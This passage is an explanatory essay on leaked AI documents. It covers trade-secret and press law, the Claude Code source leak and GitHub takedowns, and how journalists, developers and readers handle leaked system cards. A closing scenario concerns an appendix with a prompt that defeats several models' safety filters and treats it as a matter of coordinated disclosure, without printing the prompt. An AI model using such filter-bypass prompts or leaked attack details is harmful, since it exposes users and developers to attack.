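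On this reasoning, any trade secrets in the Mythos draft may well have remained protected while it sat unnoticed on Anthropic's server, but they almost certainly lost that protection once copies of the full text were circulating online. Anything Anthropic had not exposed, such as the model's architecture, could still be a trade secret.

A developer must also have taken reasonable steps to protect the information. The Innovation Attorney argues that Anthropic would struggle to show this for Claude Code, because it published the code in a public registry itself and had made a similar mistake in February 2025. Developers who downloaded the package in the normal way did not acquire it improperly.

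Some confidential documents are not trade secrets. The Digital Media Law Project's *Publishing Trade Secrets* describes a case in which a chief executive emailed all employees about the company's financial difficulties. The court found that the email had no potential economic value and was about to become public in a press release. When a developer will publish a system card within hours, parts of it are in a similar position.

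### The journalist

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) is the leading US case on whether a journalist can publish material that someone else obtained unlawfully. In 1993 an unknown person recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members. The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio commentator, who played it on air. Federal law prohibited disclosing an illegally intercepted call, but the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the First Amendment protected Vopper.

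It mattered that Vopper had played no part in the recording, that he had obtained the tape lawfully, and that the call dealt with a matter of public concern. The dissenting justices argued that people will make more illegal recordings if others can freely publish them. The majority answered that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish the person who commits it, and found no evidence that punishing publishers reduced illegal recording. The dissenters' worry has some force for AI companies, because hackers who want publicity would have more reason to steal documents that newspapers are free to print.

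*Bartnicki* protects less than people sometimes assume. The Court expressly left open whether the same rule covers trade secrets. Stephen Breyer and Sandra Day O'Connor, whose votes the six-justice majority needed, agreed only because the broadcasters had acted lawfully and the call raised a threat of physical harm. A leaked finding that a model can help make a biological weapon fits their reasoning quite well, but a leaked price list does not. Breyer also cited a standard summary of trade-secret law that permits disclosures relevant to public health or safety.

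In an earlier ruling in the DVD case, *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court accepted that a court could order a website operator to stop publishing trade secrets he had reason to know someone had acquired improperly. The Digital Media Law Project explains that the court considered the DVD code purely technical and not a matter of public concern. It also describes *Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999), in which a court refused to order a blogger to remove Ford's internal documents, although he had probably broken Michigan's trade-secret law. A publisher who avoids such an order may still have to pay damages.

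Journalists also lose much of this protection if they help take the documents, for instance by giving a source a stolen password, or if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. A reporter who received a system card under embargo therefore has much less protection than one who found the same file on an open server.

Good practice goes further than the law requires. Before publishing Nolan's article on the Mythos draft, Fortune had an outside expert assess the files, and it let Anthropic secure the data and respond. A genuine file can still contain false statements, so a reporter should check the important claims as well as the file's origin.

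Giving the company a chance to comment also helps catch mistakes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, quotes a security researcher who thought someone at Anthropic had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this, and Fortune updated the article with more comment from the company and technical clarifications from a source. A company may need only a few hours to say whether a document is genuine, but it probably needs a day or two to respond to a disputed test result.

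Reporters should leave out anything that would make an attack easier. Security researchers noticed that the leaked Claude Code source could help attackers build malicious projects that run commands on a programmer's computer before the programmer agrees to trust the project. A newspaper can leave out how to build such a project and still warn programmers not to open unfamiliar ones.

### The developer

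*When Proprietary Code Escapes* (2026), a guide from the law firm Venable, advises companies to contain a leak before they comment on it. They should stop the spread, save the logs, replace any exposed passwords or keys, and look for copies. They should then sort the material into copyrighted work, trade secrets, security-sensitive details and personal data, because each calls for a different response. A developer should also check from outside that the file is gone, including any older versions. iter.ca found that an ordinary request for the deleted Mythos draft failed even though versions of it survived, so a simple check would have missed them.

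The next step is to ask other people to take down their copies, and the Claude Code leak shows the limits of doing so. The Claude Code package contained a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code. The code was for the "harness", the software that gives the model its tools and instructions, and did not include the model's weights. Anthropic said no sensitive customer data or credentials had leaked. It withdrew the package and sent a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The law encourages websites to remove material quickly when a copyright owner complains, before a court has reviewed the claim.

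Anthropic's notice listed one repository (a project's collection of files) and nearly 100 forks (copies made by other users). Ars Technica reports that GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed to the same extent. Many were legitimate copies of Anthropic's own public repository. PiunikaWeb (2026) gives the example of Theo, a developer whose fork contained none of the leaked code, only a proposed edit. GitHub had promised in *A Better DMCA Process* to avoid this problem by requiring copyright owners to report each fork explicitly.

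*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed its request within hours to one repository and 96 forks. The figure in the title counts affected repositories, not notices. A notice often affects many repositories. In 2025, GitHub received 2,661 notices that affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 each.

The takedown removed many exact copies from GitHub, which made the code harder for casual users to find, but copies remained on sites that refused to cooperate. Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, had also used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of the program in another programming language overnight. The rewrite received 100,000 bookmarks and was still online a month later.

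Anthropic's copyright claim may also be weak, because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code and US copyright law requires a human author. However, the law firm Bean, Kinney & Korman warns that feeding leaked code into an AI system may break the law even if the resulting program does not infringe copyright.

No takedown could undo what competitors had already learned from the leaked code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) described the product roadmap as the main revelation, because others had already partly worked out how Claude Code functioned. The code contained 44 finished but unreleased features.

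For a leaked system card, a takedown would be even less effective. Copyright protects the developer's wording but not the facts, so anyone could still report the test scores. Developers should save takedown requests for material such as personal data, keys and attack methods, where removing even some of the copies helps. Trying to suppress an unfavourable safety result will probably just draw attention to it.

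Developers should normally confirm when a leaked document is genuine, as Anthropic did with both of its leaks, because readers otherwise waste time arguing about whether it was forged. They have good reason not to confirm that an attack method works. But a company that denies every fake method and declines to comment only on real ones reveals which are real, so it should decline to comment on all alleged attack methods.

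When a document leaks, the developer should say which statements are out of date and what has replaced them, since calling it an early draft corrects little. If the official document is finished, the developer can publish it early. If tests are still running, a page with the completed results and a list of what is missing would be better than rushing the rest.

### The reader

Readers should give more weight to completed test results in a leaked draft than to its conclusions about risk or its release plans. Test results are likely to stay in the final version, as the scores in Google's leaked Gemini card did. Conclusions about risk may change when more results come in, and release plans can change for many other reasons. Readers should also give more weight to an unwelcome admission than to a boast, since the company had less reason to invent it.

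A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much a draft should change a reader's opinion. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, then sees a draft with the claim that it has. Staff sometimes write a cautious version first, so suppose this claim appears in drafts 90% of the time when it is true and 15% of the time when it is false. The probability then rises to 40%. If the same claim appears in a final card, where false alarms occur only 2% of the time, the probability rises to 83%. A draft can therefore justify urgent questions even when its claim is probably false.

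### Three invented documents

Suppose someone with no duty of confidentiality finds three files in a developer's open folder a week before a launch.

| Document | Whom to tell | What a journalist may publish | After what delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table of benchmark scores | The developer | All of it, labelled as a draft | One day for comment |
| A draft admitting that the model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons | The developer, then California's Attorney General | The admission, its date and the state of the safeguards, but not the tasks the model helps with most | Three days, or a week if the developer is repairing a particular safeguard |
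| An appendix with a prompt that defeats the filters of this model and two rivals' models | The security teams of all three developers | At first, only that a weakness exists; later, how it worked | 90 days for the method, or sooner if all three have fixed it |

In all three cases, the journalist should wait until the developer has closed the folder.

The benchmark table matters least. The public will see the scores within a week, and seeing them sooner makes nobody safer, so the finder has little reason to pass them on. It seems acceptable for a journalist to publish them if the report makes clear that the scores could change, because newspapers have no duty to protect a company's marketing schedule, though some people would disagree.

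The admission has the strongest claim to publication, particularly if staff are already using the model and the company's latest public report says that no model has crossed the threshold. It is also the disclosure that *Bartnicki* is most likely to protect, because it concerns physical safety. The developer still needs time to respond, because a later assessment may have reversed the conclusion. If so, the journalist should report both conclusions and the reason for the change.

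The best argument against publishing the leaked document is that staff who fear leaks may stop writing down their doubts, which would make future assessments worse. That might justify waiting for the official card if the model is tightly controlled and launch is only a week away. But an unreleased model can already harm outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and the company may postpone both the launch and the card. Waiting three days before publishing is a reasonable compromise.

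The finder should stop reading the appendix as soon as its purpose is clear, and should not try the prompt. Telling the two rivals means more people will know the method, but their customers are exposed too. People will disagree about whether to announce the weakness before anyone has fixed it. An early announcement lets businesses rely less on the filters but also encourages attackers to look for the prompt, so it is worth making only if users can protect themselves.

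It is harder to agree on what to do if one developer has done nothing after 90 days. In software, the researcher would normally publish the details. Here, an independent tester could publish how often the prompt succeeds against that developer's model, which would put pressure on the company without making the prompt public. If the appendix contained working instructions for making a pathogen, no delay would make them safe to publish.
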